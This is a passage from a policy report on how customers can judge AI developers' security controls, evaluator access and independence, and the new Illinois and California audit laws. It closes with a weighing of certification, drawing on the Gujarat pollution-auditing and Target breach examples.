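For the rest, customers depend on what developers write about themselves. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, mostly describe what a model can do and how it behaved in tests. Security announcements mention some controls. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic said that it required two people to authorize access to model weights and had tightened its change management. Those controls were mainly meant to prevent theft, and requiring two people to approve access to the weights does not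 mean that more than one person has read the training code.

California's law on frontier AI also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes. An assessor who reads such a document, a system card or a risk report should look for four facts:

- how many people must approve a change to the training code
- who can overwrite the weights
- whether the developer compares the hash from the end of training with the hash of the deployed model
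- whether anyone outside the company has checked these answers

A document that answers all four is still a declaration, but it gives a later auditor something definite to test.

### Access and independence

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall short of this. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve research team members and choose which staff the teams speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages.

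OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Developers also worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. This concern justifies rules about what assessors may copy or publish, such as the METR and Redwood pilot's requirement that its devices stay on the premises. The concern is a weaker reason to control whom assessors interview, because the person who knows about a skipped review may not be on the approved list.

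Publication rules also affect how much a reader can conclude from a report. In the summer pilot, OpenAI received 61 pages while the public got a broad summary, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo has better terms. It can publish information it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

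Anthropic has made a similar commitment. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, goes further. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the developer, accept no payment that depends on their findings and disclose what access they had.

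Laws have begun to set some of these conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to have an outside audit every year. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit covers compliance with the act and the internal controls for it, so it may not examine training records or code review.

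The auditor must receive all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Latham & Watkins notes that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer may pay the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result. The hospital would see little of the outcome, because the developer has to publish only a "high-level summary", within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Even the state has no explicit right to the unredacted report, as DLA Piper (2026) points out, though the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

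California will require auditors to register from January 2029 if they check an AI company's controls for compliance with state law. The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from evaluating their own work or negotiating for a job with the company during an audit. A person who had a major part in the work under audit can't audit it for 12 months after leaving the company. Each report must describe anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gap in evidence or access. A private assessment for a hospital would usually fall outside this law, but the hospital can include the same reporting requirement in its contract.

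The White House accord that six companies signed in September calls for an external auditor or evaluator, as well as internal controls and a board committee. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both keep their promise with audits whose results can't be compared.

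Most of these arrangements still let the developer choose the auditor, and Illinois also lets the developer pay the auditor. There is good evidence from pollution auditing that this matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the real figures were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran a two-year experiment that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. AI audits involve more judgment than measuring emissions, so a friendly auditor probably has even more room to favor the developer.

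### Is certification worth having?

With certification, an outside body examines a supplier once and customers rely on its certificate. Supporters say this lets customers compare suppliers. SLSA uses numbered levels for the same purpose, since even a buyer who knows little about security can see that level 3 is better than level 2. Comparison also puts pressure on suppliers to invest in security. CoSAI expects those that do to gain market share once customers can identify them. A shared certificate, like the withdrawn US attestation form, also saves work for both suppliers and customers.

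Opponents object to the cost and the paperwork. Even a level 1 audit in the proposal for frontier developers would cost more than many small vendors could pay, though auditing one small company should be much cheaper. A fixed list of requirements also encourages suppliers to produce documents instead of improving security. Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Standards may also fall behind. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

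The third objection is false confidence. A well-known example is the American retailer Target, which passed its certification under the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. Within three months, intruders who had stolen a refrigeration contractor's password took the details of about 40 million payment cards. One case can't show how often certified companies are breached, but it does show that even a new certificate doesn't rule out a breach.

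The British government reports more encouraging results for Cyber Essentials, its certificate for basic security controls. It says organizations with those controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. That figure probably overstates the effect, because careful organizations are more likely to apply, but the certificate would still be good value for its low price if it caused only part of the difference. Cyber Essentials requires a few specific measures, such as installing security updates promptly. Certifying that a company develops AI securely is much harder, because the assessor must judge many more things.

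Certification makes the most sense for platforms that many customers share. If an auditor certifies the cloud service that ran the vendor's fine-tuning, thousands of companies can rely on the same audit, and each can still check its own training record. A certificate for the vendor as a whole would only be evidence of the vendor's usual practice, so the hospital would still need the records for its own file.
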